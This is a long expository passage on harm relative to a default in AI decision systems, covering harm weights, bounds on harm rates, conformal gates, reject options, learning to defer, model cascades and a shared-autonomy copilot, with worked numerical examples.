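The effect can be large. Suppose a hospital uses treatment 1, and a new treatment saves a share *p* of patients, regardless of whether treatment 1 would have saved them. The expected benefit of switching is 0.2 × *p* and the expected harm is 0.8 × (1 − *p*). With *w* = 1, switching is worthwhile once *p* passes 80%. With *w* = 2, the new treatment has to save about 89%. Richens and colleagues use weights up to λ = 100 to choose a drug dose, with no drug as the default. At that weight, the new treatment would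 have to save more than 99.7% of patients, so the hospital would reject one that saved 99%.

However, the result depends on who gains and who loses. If the new treatment saves everyone treatment 1 would have saved, plus one more patient, it does no harm, and the hospital should switch whatever the weight. The criterion penalizes only changes that make some cases worse in order to improve others. Many people would find that reasonable when the cases are patients, but it is hard to see why a website's owner should care which 880 sentences are correct.

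Another argument for using the status quo as the default is that the person chose it. Richens and colleagues describe an AI assistant that manages an investment for Alice. She has put in $80 and can expect a return of $100, give or take $100. The assistant can scale her investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a certain $10 to her return. An assistant that maximizes expected return scales the investment up twentyfold, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. An assistant that penalizes risk never makes the $10 trade, however strong the penalty, and cancels the investment if the penalty is strong enough. An assistant that penalizes harm, with Alice's own investment as the default, makes the $10 trade if the penalty is strong enough and never lowers her expected return, so this default protects her from both recklessness and overcaution.

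Giving extra weight to harm can also preserve nearly all of the benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their method to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with no drug as the default. A dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

Neither group of researchers offers a general rule for choosing a default, and both regard this flexibility as an advantage. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain. People disagree about whether that is harm, and Beckers and colleagues attribute this to disagreement about the right default utility. This clarifies what the dispute is about but doesn't resolve the moral question. A developer who is unsure which default to use can at least report results against more than one, such as the system already in use and no system at all.

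### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, covers a case much like the copy-editor's. Anthropic warns against making substantive edits when a user asks for better flow. The default here applies only to the content, since the user wants new phrasing but presumably wants the content left alone.

Anthropic also writes that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe". So harm can't be measured against inaction for every request, because a model that refused everything would then do no harm by definition.

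In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI (2025) makes inaction the default only when two root-level principles conflict. Root-level principles are the rules that neither users nor developers can override. The February version (OpenAI, 2025) had the same rule but called that level "platform". Most of these rules are prohibitions, and a model that does nothing breaks no prohibition, so inaction is a sensible way to resolve a conflict between them. It works less well for duties to act. In the October version, OpenAI also promises ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, which a silent model can't give them.

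OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations that their instructions don't address. One of the new version's five underlying values is to minimize harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

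Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the ranking of instructions "fundamentally unchanged", though that doesn't guarantee that every rule within it survived. The principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects moved from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it.

The new version also covers what a model should do when it expects a user to regret a decision. OpenAI gives the example of an angry email, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. The model can point out that the user may later regret sending it, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The default is therefore the user's own choice, even though some users would be better off if the model refused to send the email.

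## Is it enough to beat the default on average?

Beating the default on average is enough if a gain makes up for a loss of the same size and nobody can tell beforehand who will be worse off. Otherwise, a system can raise the average and still not be good enough.

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, describe an intervention that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. It raises the average outcome, so a decision-maker who looks only at averages would give it to everyone, including the 40% it harms.

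### Averages, subgroups and individuals

Whether that is acceptable depends on the level at which the do-no-harm criterion applies. The weakest version requires only that the system do no worse than the default on average, and the 60/40 intervention meets it.

A stricter version requires the same for every subgroup identifiable in advance. If the 40% who lose are all over 65, the intervention fails, and the gate should fall back for everyone over 65. If nothing known about the losers sets them apart, every subgroup has roughly the same 60/40 split and the intervention passes.

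One can also protect individuals directly by capping the harm rate. The intervention fails any cap below 40%, whether or not anyone can identify the people it harms.

Meeting the subgroup version can also raise the average. Suppose a company tries a chatbot in place of its help page, and the share of visitors who solve their problem rises from 50% to 70%. Half the visitors are new and half are experienced. The success rate rises from 10% to 60% for new visitors but falls from 90% to 80% for experienced ones. A gate that sends new visitors to the chatbot and experienced ones to the help page would raise the overall rate to 75%.

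The subgroup version also helps to judge the case of the missed brain tumor from the previous section, where the hospital argued that using the AI system was the best policy overall. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, propose that a treatment harms a patient if the expected result for patients with the same relevant features is worse with the treatment than without it. They argue that this fits medical ethics better than a definition based on what would have happened to the individual, because ethicists judge doctors by a standard of due care. A doctor can meet that standard with a treatment that does as well on average as the alternative, even if some patients would have done better on the alternative. On this view, the hospital has a good defense if nothing about the scan suggested that the system would miss the tumor, but a poor one if it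 knew that the system often missed tumors of that kind.

### How much should a loss count?

The harm weight from the previous section, *w*, sets how many gains make up for one loss. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, allow losses to count for more because a physician may regard a death that a drug causes as worse than a death that the drug could have prevented. If acting costs nothing in itself, the rule is to act only if

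chance of a gain > *w* × chance of a loss.

Suppose an intervention has a 0.3 chance of a gain and a 0.2 chance of a loss. The system should act if *w* = 1, because 0.3 is more than 0.2, but not if *w* = 2, because 0.3 is less than 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The break-even weight is 1.5, as it is for the 60/40 intervention.

A high weight can lead to more deaths. If the gains and losses are lives, the treatment saves 30 patients in every 100 and kills 20, so withholding it because *w* = 2 results in 10 more deaths. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that keeping the treatment from a patient it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to a patient it would save. It is hard to see why the first should count for more. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) object to the whole approach. They think decisions should depend only on outcomes that actually happen,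 and they call it "dangerously misguided" to also count what would have happened under the other treatment.

Gelman and Mikhaeil use Russian roulette to make a similar objection. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Take the first gun as the default and assume that the two outcomes are independent. Switching to the safer gun then has a 6/42 chance of saving a player who would have died and a 5/42 chance of killing one who would have lived. Setting *w* = 2 would therefore mean keeping the more dangerous gun, which is absurd.

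Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply by applying the same numbers to a judge who can release an arrestee or impose cash bail. Bail would prevent a new arrest in about 14% of cases and cause one in about 12%. A judge wary of state coercion could reasonably choose release, although it leads to slightly more arrests. Koch and colleagues also prove that preferences with a harm weight satisfy the standard axioms of decision theory, as long as the preferences cover what would happen under every option. The same preferences can break the axioms if they are described only by what actually happens.

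The proof shows that a weight above 1 can be coherent, but not that anyone should use one. The bail example is persuasive partly because detention is a burden even when it has no effect on arrests, and one could count that burden as an ordinary harm of acting. Using a weight above 1 requires a reason like this to treat a loss as worse than a missed gain. Russian roulette provides no such reason, because neither gun is a natural default.

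### Why nobody can count the people harmed

Using a weight or a cap requires knowing how many people the system harms. Usually nobody can find out, because each visitor in the company's trial gets either the chatbot or the help page, not both.

A trial does limit the possibilities, and Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, worked out the tightest limits. Write *p*₀ for the success rate under the default, *p*₁ for the success rate with the system, and *H* for the harm rate. Everyone harmed would succeed under the default, so *H* can't exceed *p*₀. Everyone harmed also fails with the system, so *H* can't exceed 1 − *p*₁. And if the system lowers the success rate, it must harm at least enough people to account for the drop. Therefore

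max(0, *p*₀ − *p*₁) ≤ *H* ≤ min(*p*₀, 1 − *p*₁).

For the chatbot, *p*₀ is 50% and *p*₁ is 70%, so the harm rate could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. The table shows the two extremes, which would produce identical trial results.

| Visitors who would | Lowest possible harm | Highest possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| succeed either way | 50% | 20% |
| succeed only with the chatbot | 20% | 50% |
| succeed only with the help page | 0% | 30% |
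| fail either way | 30% | 0% |

Sometimes the uncertainty doesn't matter. The share of visitors who gain is always 20 points above the share who lose, so with *w* = 1 the chatbot is worth using whatever the harm rate is. It is still worth using at any weight below 5/3, because even in the worst case 50% of visitors gain and 30% lose. With *w* = 2, however, the answer depends on whether the harm rate is below 20%, and a larger trial of the same kind would not settle that. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest choosing the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. They tried this on right heart catheterization, an invasive diagnostic procedure, and the resulting rules varied substantially with the weight and the comparison policy.

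Knowing more about each person narrows the range of possible harm rates. Applying Kallus's limits separately to new and experienced visitors gives a harm rate of 0 to 10% for the new ones and 10 to 20% for the experienced ones. Across all visitors, the range becomes 5 to 15% instead of 0 to 30%. The chatbot must therefore be harming some visitors, which we could not tell from the overall success rates.

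None of this is necessary when one can score both outputs on the same input, as with the copy-editor. A developer can run tests on a program with and without a patch, and a hospital can have both a doctor and an AI system read the same scans. Chanda and colleagues could count the answers that the advice changed from right to wrong, because their physicians had first answered without it. The trial by Bean and colleagues supports only a range, because each person got only one option.

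### A gate that caps the harm rate

A developer who doesn't know the harm rate can still keep its highest possible value under a cap. In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) study how to get the largest average benefit within such a cap. They begin with a much-debated example in which a treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points in both women and men. It harms no women, but among men it saves 49% and kills 21%. They don't claim to know whether men should get the treatment, but they argue that women should get it first if there isn't enough for everyone.

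When outcomes are either success or failure, their general rule ranks groups by average gain divided by the highest possible harm rate. In one numerical example, switching treatments raises success from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. The first group gains more, 50 points against 40. But the switch could harm up to 15% of the first group and at most 5% of the second, so the second group ranks first.

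A cap set this way has the same effect as a harm weight. If the budget runs out at groups with a ratio of 1, the policy treats the same groups as a decision-maker with *w* = 2 who assumes the worst about harm. In general, the implied weight is 1 plus the ratio at the cutoff.

Jin and Egami's method, conformal policy learning, turns data from a randomized trial into a gate of this kind. "Conformal" refers to a family of statistical methods that compare a new case with past cases set aside for the purpose. The gate works as follows:

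1. For each new person, start from the harm hypothesis: this person would succeed under the default and fail with the system. The gate acts only if there is strong evidence against it.
2. Give the past cases proxy labels, because nobody knows which of them fit the harm hypothesis. Mark as possibly harmed everyone who got the system and failed, and everyone who got the default and succeeded. The marks catch every real case of harm along with many others, so they err on the side of caution.
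3. Choose the calibration cases, which are past cases that played no part in training the prediction models. For each kind of person, keep only the half of the trial in which the models predict fewer marks. Among the company's new visitors, 10% of those with the help page succeed and 40% of those with the chatbot fail, so the method keeps the ones with the help page. This matches the upper limit in Kallus's formula.
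4. Rank people by predicted gain divided by predicted worst-case harm. Count the marked calibration cases that rank at least as high as the new person, add 1, and divide by the number of calibration cases plus 1. The result is the new person's p-value.
5. Act if the p-value is no higher than the cap and the predicted gain is positive. Otherwise, fall back to the default.

Suppose there are 999 calibration cases and the cap is 2.5%. If 19 marked cases rank at least as high as the new person, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 2%, and the gate acts. If 40 do, the p-value is 4.1% and the gate falls back. In effect, the method sets a cutoff in the ranking where the marked cases above it make up 2.5% of the calibration set. New people come from the same population, so on average no more than 2.5% of them will both rank above that cutoff and suffer harm.

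The guarantee holds for trials of any size and however poor the prediction models are, though poor models make the gate less useful. It assumes that the trial assigned people to options at random, with known probabilities, that new people come from the same population as the trial, that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, and that each outcome is either a success or a failure. Without a randomized trial, the guarantee is only approximate and requires a good model either of the outcomes or of who got which option. In simulations where both models were wrong, the harm rate sometimes moderately exceeded the cap.

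The cap applies to everyone who comes to the gate, including those who get the default. A gate that let the system act on a random 2.5% of people would therefore meet the cap even if the system harmed all of those people. A developer worried about a particular group can calibrate on that group alone, which gives the group its own cap.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Jin and Egami tried the method on an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated how strongly they believed it. A GPT model then argued against the theory with some participants and had a neutral conversation with the others. The original study found that the arguments reduced belief by 20% on average.

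In the reanalysis, success meant a belief score below 50 after the conversation. The argument left a participant worse off if they would score below 50 after the neutral conversation but not after the argument. Jin and Egami set the cap at 2.5% and tested the gate on 667 participants held out from training and calibration. The harm figures in the table are estimated upper limits.

| Who gets the AI's arguments | Number of people | Estimated success rate | Estimated harm rate, at most |
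|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 667 | 27.4% | 3.9% |
| Nobody | 0 | 10.0% | 0% |
| A random 2.5% | 16 | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Those the gate selects for the best average result | 605 | 25.4% | 2.5% |
| Those the gate selects to reach as many people as possible | 615 | 25.0% | 2.1% |

Both versions of the gate kept most of the benefit while falling back for fewer than a tenth of participants. The version designed for the best average mainly selected people with firm beliefs. This makes sense because firm believers rarely drop below 50 without the arguments, so they have little to lose.

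The gate's value is less clear. By these estimates, using it lost about 13 successes among the 667 participants and prevented at most about 10 cases of harm. The 13 is already a net figure, so with *w* = 1 it would have been better to argue with everyone. The margins of error are also wide. The 3.9% for treating everyone has a standard error of 1.1 points and is itself an upper limit, so the true harm rate may have been under the cap even without the gate.

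A 2.5% cap is also looser than it looks, because only about 10% of participants would have ended below 50 without the arguments. The cap would therefore allow a conditional harm rate of up to about 25%. For the copy-editor, whose default is right 90% of the time, the same cap would allow a conditional harm rate of less than 3%.

### When only the average is safe

Conformal policy learning needs data in which similar people got different options. Many official rules produce no such data, because they treat identical cases the same way. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, studied a rule of this kind used in Dane County, Wisconsin, to help judges decide on bail. The rule gives arrestees points for risk factors such as earlier violent convictions, and it flags anyone with four or more points as at elevated risk of a new violent crime. Nobody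 with three points gets a flag, so the records contain no direct evidence of what a flag would do in such a case.

The researchers had 1,891 cases from an experiment that randomized whether the judge saw the rule's output. To estimate a range of possible effects for the cases without data, they assumed that the effect of a flag changes only gradually from one point total to the next. They then calculated each possible threshold's worst result within that range and chose the threshold whose worst result was best. The existing threshold is one of the candidates, so the method replaces it only with one that would do better even in the worst case.

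The outcome depended on how bad a violent crime is compared with an unnecessary flag. If the crime is less than 11 times as bad, the method raises the threshold to six points, which would remove 95% of the flags. At 11 times or more, it falls back to the existing threshold of four. The evidence about crime was weak either way, and the method could recommend a change only because the researchers had counted each flag as a harm. When they instead counted the judge's decision to require cash bail as the harm, they found no change that was safe after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

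Ben-Michael and colleagues' guarantee is weaker than the one from conformal policy learning. They worked at 80% confidence, which leaves up to a one-in-five chance that the new rule is worse than the old one, and more if effects don't change gradually. The guarantee also covers only the average. Some people might commit a violent crime under the new rule who would not have done so under the old one, and the method doesn't limit how many.

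### Shortlists that limit human choice

The trade-off between average and individual results also appears when an AI system restricts what a person can choose. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) studied systems that give an expert a shortlist of answers and require the expert to pick one. The restriction is there so that the expert doesn't have to judge when to trust the system. But if the right answer isn't on the list, an expert who would have found it alone will get it wrong.

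To measure this harm without deploying the system, Straitouri and colleagues assume that shortening a list never hurts a person as long as the right answer stays on it. The system can then do harm only by leaving out a right answer that the person would have chosen alone. One can count such cases from records of people working alone, and allow only settings that keep the count under a cap. Nobody can check the assumption, because it concerns what the same person would have chosen from two different lists. A weaker version about success rates is testable, but it gives only a range for the harm rate, often a wide one.

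The researchers tested the method on distorted photographs that people had to sort into 16 categories. Every system that removed any options did some harm, and a 1% cap on harm ruled out the shortlists that made people most accurate. The same pattern appeared in a dataset of about 194,000 choices that 2,751 people had made from actual shortlists. Both datasets used the same kind of distorted photographs, so the trade-off may be milder or steeper in other fields such as medicine.

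A cap on harm alone also permits a list of every option, which helps nobody. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) therefore adds a requirement to be useful. The person and the AI system build the shortlist together, and the method aims to add something the person lacks as well as avoid harm. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) defines both requirements for an exchange in which the person proposes a list and the system revises it. If the right answer is on the person's list, the system should nearly always keep it, which limits the conditional harm rate. If the answer is missing, the system should usually add it, which sets a minimum recovery rate. The method looks for the shortest lists that meet both requirements. This becomes harder over several rounds, because the system's earlier suggestions can influence what the person proposes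 next, and the person's later lists no longer show what they would have thought of alone.

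## When should a model's answer give way to a fallback?

A system should use the fallback instead of the model's answer when the fallback is more likely to be right, by enough to outweigh any added drawbacks of using it. The model's confidence alone isn't enough to decide this, because the fallback may be worse than a low-confidence answer or better than a high-confidence one. The main difficulty is estimating how reliable each option is on a particular input before the right answer is known.

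### Chow's rule

The classic version of the problem has no fallback in it, only a price for not answering. Chow proposed it in 1970 for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, and Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give a modern treatment. In the simplest case, an error costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and rejecting an input costs a fixed amount *d*. If the model's best answer is right with probability *p*, answering costs 1 − *p* on average. The model should answer when that is less than *d*, which means when

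*p* > 1 − *d*.

If *d* is 0.2, one error is as bad as five rejections, and the model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same rejection penalty for a choice between two categories. If these are "tumor" and "no tumor", the model reports a tumor when the probability of one is above 0.8, reports none when it is below 0.2, and rejects the scan in between. The model gives the same answer at 0.88 as at 0.96, so the gate only has to determine which side of each threshold a case falls on.

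In practice, a rejected input usually goes to somebody or something that can also be wrong, and more often on some inputs than on others. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a price that varies from input to input, which is all we need to bring in a fallback. If the fallback is right with probability *q* and costs *c* to use, rejecting an input costs 1 − *q* + *c* on average. Put that in place of *d*, and the model should answer when

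*p* > *q* − *c*.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves the equivalent rule for two models, which is to switch to the second when *q* − *p* is more than *c*. Chow's original rule is the special case in which *q* − *c* is the same for every input.

Falling back can also save time. Somebody has to review an edit but not an unchanged sentence, so an edit should be more likely to be right than the original by enough to justify the time spent reviewing it.

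This rule weights gains and losses equally. If the harm weight *w* is above 1, the choice depends not only on *p* and *q* but also on how often the model and the fallback fail on the same inputs. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the fallback 80%. If the model fails only where the fallback would also have failed, using it gives a 10% chance of a gain and no chance of a loss. If it fails only where the fallback would have succeeded, using it gives a 20% chance of a gain and a 10% chance of a loss. With *w* = 3, a decision-maker should use the model in the first case and the fallback in the second.

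### Why confidence misleads

If the fallback takes almost no time or money to use, the system should choose whichever answer is more likely to be right. It should keep a model's answer that is 60% likely to be right if the fallback is only 40% likely to be right, but replace one that is 90% likely to be right if the fallback is at 95%. A gate that accepts the model's answer only when confidence is above 80% makes the wrong choice in both cases.

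The damage can be large enough that the system does worse with the gate than without it. An invented example has 1,000 questions of three kinds and a model whose confidence is always accurate.

| Kind of question | Number | Model right | Fallback right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 98% | 95% | Model |
| Medium | 300 | 90% | 95% | Fallback |
| Hard | 200 | 60% | 40% | Model |

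| Gate | Expected errors |
|---|---|
| Always use the model | 120 |
| Fall back when confidence is below 80% | 160 |
| Fall back when confidence is below 95% | 145 |
| Always fall back | 160 |
| Use whichever is more likely to be right | 105 |

No confidence threshold does better here than having no gate. The best gate falls back only on the medium questions, but any threshold that triggers the fallback on those also triggers it on the hard ones.

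Real cases can have the same shape. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel describe a model that is bad at detecting a type of melanoma without pigment. It would normally pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should answer despite its doubts. (A model reconsidering its own answer faces a similar choice, which the next section takes up.)

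### Selective classification

Many researchers nevertheless judge a gate by the model's answers alone. In selective classification, where the model may reject inputs, they measure coverage, the share of inputs it accepts, and selective risk, its average loss on those inputs. In the example, answering everything gives a coverage of 100% and an error rate of 12%. Rejecting answers below 80% confidence cuts coverage to 80% and the error rate to 5%. Raising the threshold to 95% cuts them to 50% and 2%. Plotting these pairs for every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve, a common way to compare confidence measures.

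A developer can set the threshold by fixing a penalty for each rejection, by capping the selective risk and maximizing coverage, or by setting a minimum coverage and minimizing the risk. Franc and colleagues prove that all three lead to the same kind of gate, which accepts an input when its expected loss is below some threshold. An input exactly on the threshold may require a random draw. A developer can build this gate from any score that ranks inputs correctly from least to most risky, even without accurate probabilities.

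But selective risk leaves out what happens to the rejected inputs. The 80% threshold cut the error rate on accepted answers from 12% to 5%, while the whole system's errors rose from 120 to 160. The measure makes sense when each rejection carries a fixed penalty, or when whoever receives the rejected inputs is about equally reliable on all of them. Otherwise, the gate has to account for the fallback's strengths and weaknesses.

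### Learning to defer

Learning to defer trains a gate to decide when a model's answer should give way to a fallback. The usual setup has a classifier, a gate and an "expert", which may be a person or another model, and the developer can't change how the expert answers.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write down the quantity that matters, which they call the system loss. If all errors are equally bad, it is

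P(the model answers and is wrong) + P(the gate defers and the expert is wrong).

To estimate the system's error rate, a developer needs inputs with both the right answer and the expert's answer. Minimizing it is much harder. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, each in a direction that lowers the loss. A count of errors doesn't provide that direction, because it stays flat under most small adjustments and then jumps. Minimization is also hard because the best gate depends on where the classifier is weak, and the best classifier in turn depends on which inputs the gate will send it.

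*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) shows that finding a good classifier and gate together can be hard even when both are very simple. In the case it studies, each divides the inputs with a single straight cut, and some such pair makes no errors on the data. A perfect straight-cut classifier alone is easy for a computer to find, if one exists. But the paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a pair that does even slightly better than a coin flip, unless two classes of problems, NP and RP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. This is a worst-case result, and real data may be easier. The paper also gives an exact method that works on moderately sized problems.

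The practical way around the difficulty is a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that is easier to minimize and whose minimum lies in the right place. Mozannar and Sontag add one output to the classifier, for "defer". The network gives every category and the defer option a share *s*, and the shares add up to 1. Whichever option has the largest share wins. On each training example, the loss is

−log *s*(right category) − [expert is right] × log *s*(defer),

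where the bracket is 1 if the expert got that example right and 0 otherwise. The negative logarithm is zero for a share of 1 and grows without limit as the share approaches 0. So the first term always pushes up the right category, as in ordinary training. The second term pushes up the defer option, but only on examples where the expert was right. Because the shares have to add up to 1, the two compete.

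Suppose that, for inputs of a given kind, the model's best guess is right with probability *p* and the expert is right with probability *q*. The average loss is lowest when the best guess gets a share of *p*/(1 + *q*) and deferring gets *q*/(1 + *q*). Since both have the same denominator, the network defers when *q* is larger than *p*. For example, a 60% model and a 40% expert get shares of 0.43 and 0.29, so the model answers. A 90% model and a 95% expert get 0.46 and 0.49, so it defers. If consulting the expert has a cost, the loss can include it.

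### What "consistent" guarantees

Researchers call a surrogate loss consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the loss they care about. The standard version, Bayes-consistency, assumes that training can choose among all possible functions and get arbitrarily close to the minimum. Mozannar and Sontag's loss is Bayes-consistent, but no real network meets that assumption, and the guarantee may mean little for a limited class of models. Mozannar and colleagues found that, when the classifier and the rule for deferring were both linear, this loss and the other methods of the time failed to find a good pair even though a perfect one existed.

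Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) distinguish two guarantees that take the kind of model into account. Realizable consistency means that if some model of the chosen kind makes no errors, minimizing the surrogate loss finds a model that makes none. A consistency bound limits how far the system loss can be from its best value, given how far the surrogate loss is from its own best value, so it also applies when training is imperfect. Neither guarantee implies the other when the system can defer to an expert. For systems with several experts, Mao and colleagues construct a surrogate loss with both guarantees.

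Even that doesn't ensure good results. When Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) tested the loss in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, the system reached only 70.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, against about 91% for an ordinary classifier with no experts. On a forest-cover dataset, it deferred every input. Consistency concerns only where the loss's minimum lies, and training may not reach it. One likely reason for the poor results is that the loss gives only a weak signal when the network's share for the good options is small, so training can stall far from the minimum.

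### Training together or adding a gate afterwards

A simpler method than joint training is to train the classifier as usual, train another model to predict whether the expert will be right, and use whichever has the higher estimated chance of success. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that this method is also consistent, but object that the classifier can't adapt to the expert. For example, the expert may be perfect on one large group of inputs, while the classifier is too simple to handle both that group and a smaller one. If the classifier is trained alone, it compromises between the groups and may do badly on both. Training it with the gate allows it to leave the large group to the expert and learn the small one.

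The advantage of joint training is clearest when the model is limited or data are scarce. In simulations of the two-group situation, joint training beat the separate gate by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only with a version of the loss that ignores the right category whenever the expert is right, so the classifier learns only from the expert's mistakes. With the ordinary loss, the two methods performed equally well. On CIFAR-10, with an artificial expert that knew some categories perfectly and guessed on the rest, joint training led by about 1 point. With only 2,000 training images, it led 70.1% to 62.3%.

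The same researchers also ran a test with human labels for the photographs, drawing one person's label at random to stand in for an expert.

| | Accuracy of the whole system | Share of images the model handles |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 95.2% | 0% |
| Gate added afterwards | 95.1% | 79.5% |
| Joint training | 96.3% | 51.7% |

If people's time is free, the separate gate achieves nothing, since sending every image to a person would be just as accurate. But it saves four-fifths of the human work at almost no loss of accuracy, while joint training saves about half. By the rule above, the separate gate comes out ahead once asking a person costs more than about 4% of what an error costs. (Neither system was built for that price, so retraining with it might change the comparison.)

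A gate can also make a system less fair than its parts, so testing the parts separately can miss the problem. Mozannar and Sontag tested classifiers that flag hateful or offensive tweets, and measured how much more often they wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 23 points for the classifier alone and 3 points for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups, but 45 points when the two were combined with a separate gate. Joint training didn't reduce the gap significantly.

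On this evidence, joint training is worth trying if a developer can retrain the model and has the expert's answers to train it on. Users of large commercial models usually can't retrain them, which leaves adding a gate afterwards as the only option. Such a gate is also easier to replace when the expert changes.

### Cascades and the cost of the gate

A cascade runs a model that needs little compute first, then turns to a second model that needs more if the first one's confidence is low. Developers usually add this confidence check after training the models. Jitkrittum and colleagues studied why such a crude check often works well. They found that confidence is enough when ranking inputs by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second model. This holds, for instance, when the second model is equally reliable on every input.

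They identify three situations in which it can fail:

- The expensive model is a specialist. On inputs outside its specialty it may be worse than the cheap model, but low confidence sends them to it anyway.
- Some of the labels are random. Neither model can predict them, so the cascade pays for the expensive model and gains nothing.
- The inputs have changed since training, and the cheap model's confidence no longer matches its accuracy.

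Comparing both models' confidence would help with the specialist, but it requires running the heavier model on every input, so it saves no compute. If the lighter model uses 1 unit of compute per input and the heavier one uses 20, a cascade that passes on 30% of inputs uses 7 units per input on average. A gate that runs both models every time uses 21, more than running the heavier model alone.

The gate therefore has to predict how the second model would do without running it. Jitkrittum and colleagues train a small model to do this on past examples where both models' answers are known. In one version, the target is +1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was, and 0 otherwise. The trained gate estimates the chance that switching helps minus the chance that it hurts, and the cascade switches models when this estimate exceeds a threshold that reflects the extra compute the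 second model needs. They found that such gates can do significantly better than confidence in the three situations above. If the first model's answer is the default, replacing −1 with −*w* would add a harm weight.

A gate must also prevent enough errors to justify the resources it uses. In the example with 1,000 questions, a perfect gate prevented 15 errors compared with always using the model. It would be worth running only if the resources it used per question were worth less than 1.5% of the harm from one error. A real gate makes mistakes, so it would have to use even less.

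### A copilot that overrides the pilot

So far, each input has had one right answer. But when a person is steering a machine, a good action depends on where the person wants to go, and the AI system may not know. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) designed a gate for this situation in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (interventional diffusion assistance). The default is the human pilot's own action, and an AI copilot overrides it only when the copilot's action looks better for every goal the pilot might have.

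They build the system in three steps:

1. Train an expert program in a simulator, where it can see the goal. Training also produces an estimate of each action's value, meaning the total reward to expect if the expert program takes over afterwards.
2. Record 10 million of the expert's actions, delete the goals, and train the copilot on them. The copilot is a diffusion model, a type of model that generates data by removing noise. It adds some noise to the pilot's action and then removes it, which turns the action into something more like what an expert would do.
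3. At every moment, compare the estimated values of the pilot's action and the copilot's for each possible goal. Use the copilot's action if it wins for all of them, and the pilot's otherwise.

One of the test games, Lunar Lander, has the player land a spacecraft between two flags, which can appear in any of nine places. Drifting left is bad if the flags are on the right but may be correct if they are on the left, so the gate lets the pilot continue. Flipping the craft over is bad wherever the flags are, so the copilot takes over. The pilot keeps control even if the copilot's action is better for eight of the nine places.

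Eight people played the game in three modes without being told which one was on.

| | Landed on target | Crashed or flew away | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Copilot always active | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| IDA | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Players landed on target far more often with IDA than with the copilot that corrected every action, and they preferred IDA. But they also crashed more than twice as often with it. By these figures, the copilot that corrected every action would be the better choice if a crash is more than about six times as bad as missing the target without crashing.

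The gate interferes little with skilled pilots. A simulated pilot that always landed on target still did so with IDA, but its success rate fell to 93.3% when the copilot was always active. In a second game, where a robot arm has to touch targets, a simulated expert hit 18.8 targets a minute both alone and with IDA, but none with the always-active copilot, which could not determine where the target was. When IDA had to guess the range of possible targets, the expert's rate dropped slightly, to 18.0.

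McMahan and colleagues prove that IDA does at least as well as the pilot when the pilot is nearly perfect, and at least as well as the copilot when the pilot is about as bad as possible. The proof doesn't cover pilots between these extremes, where most people fall. The value estimates are calculated as if the expert program will make every later move, but the pilot will make most of them. An action that sets up a difficult maneuver could therefore score well and still be wrong for a beginner. The method also needs a way to estimate the values. The researchers used a simulator, though they suggest that recordings of experts might work instead.

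### Several experts, and what to tell them

With several experts available, the ideal rule hardly changes: use whichever of the model and the experts is most likely to be right, after accounting for costs. But the rule gets harder to learn, because adding experts can make the classifier worse.

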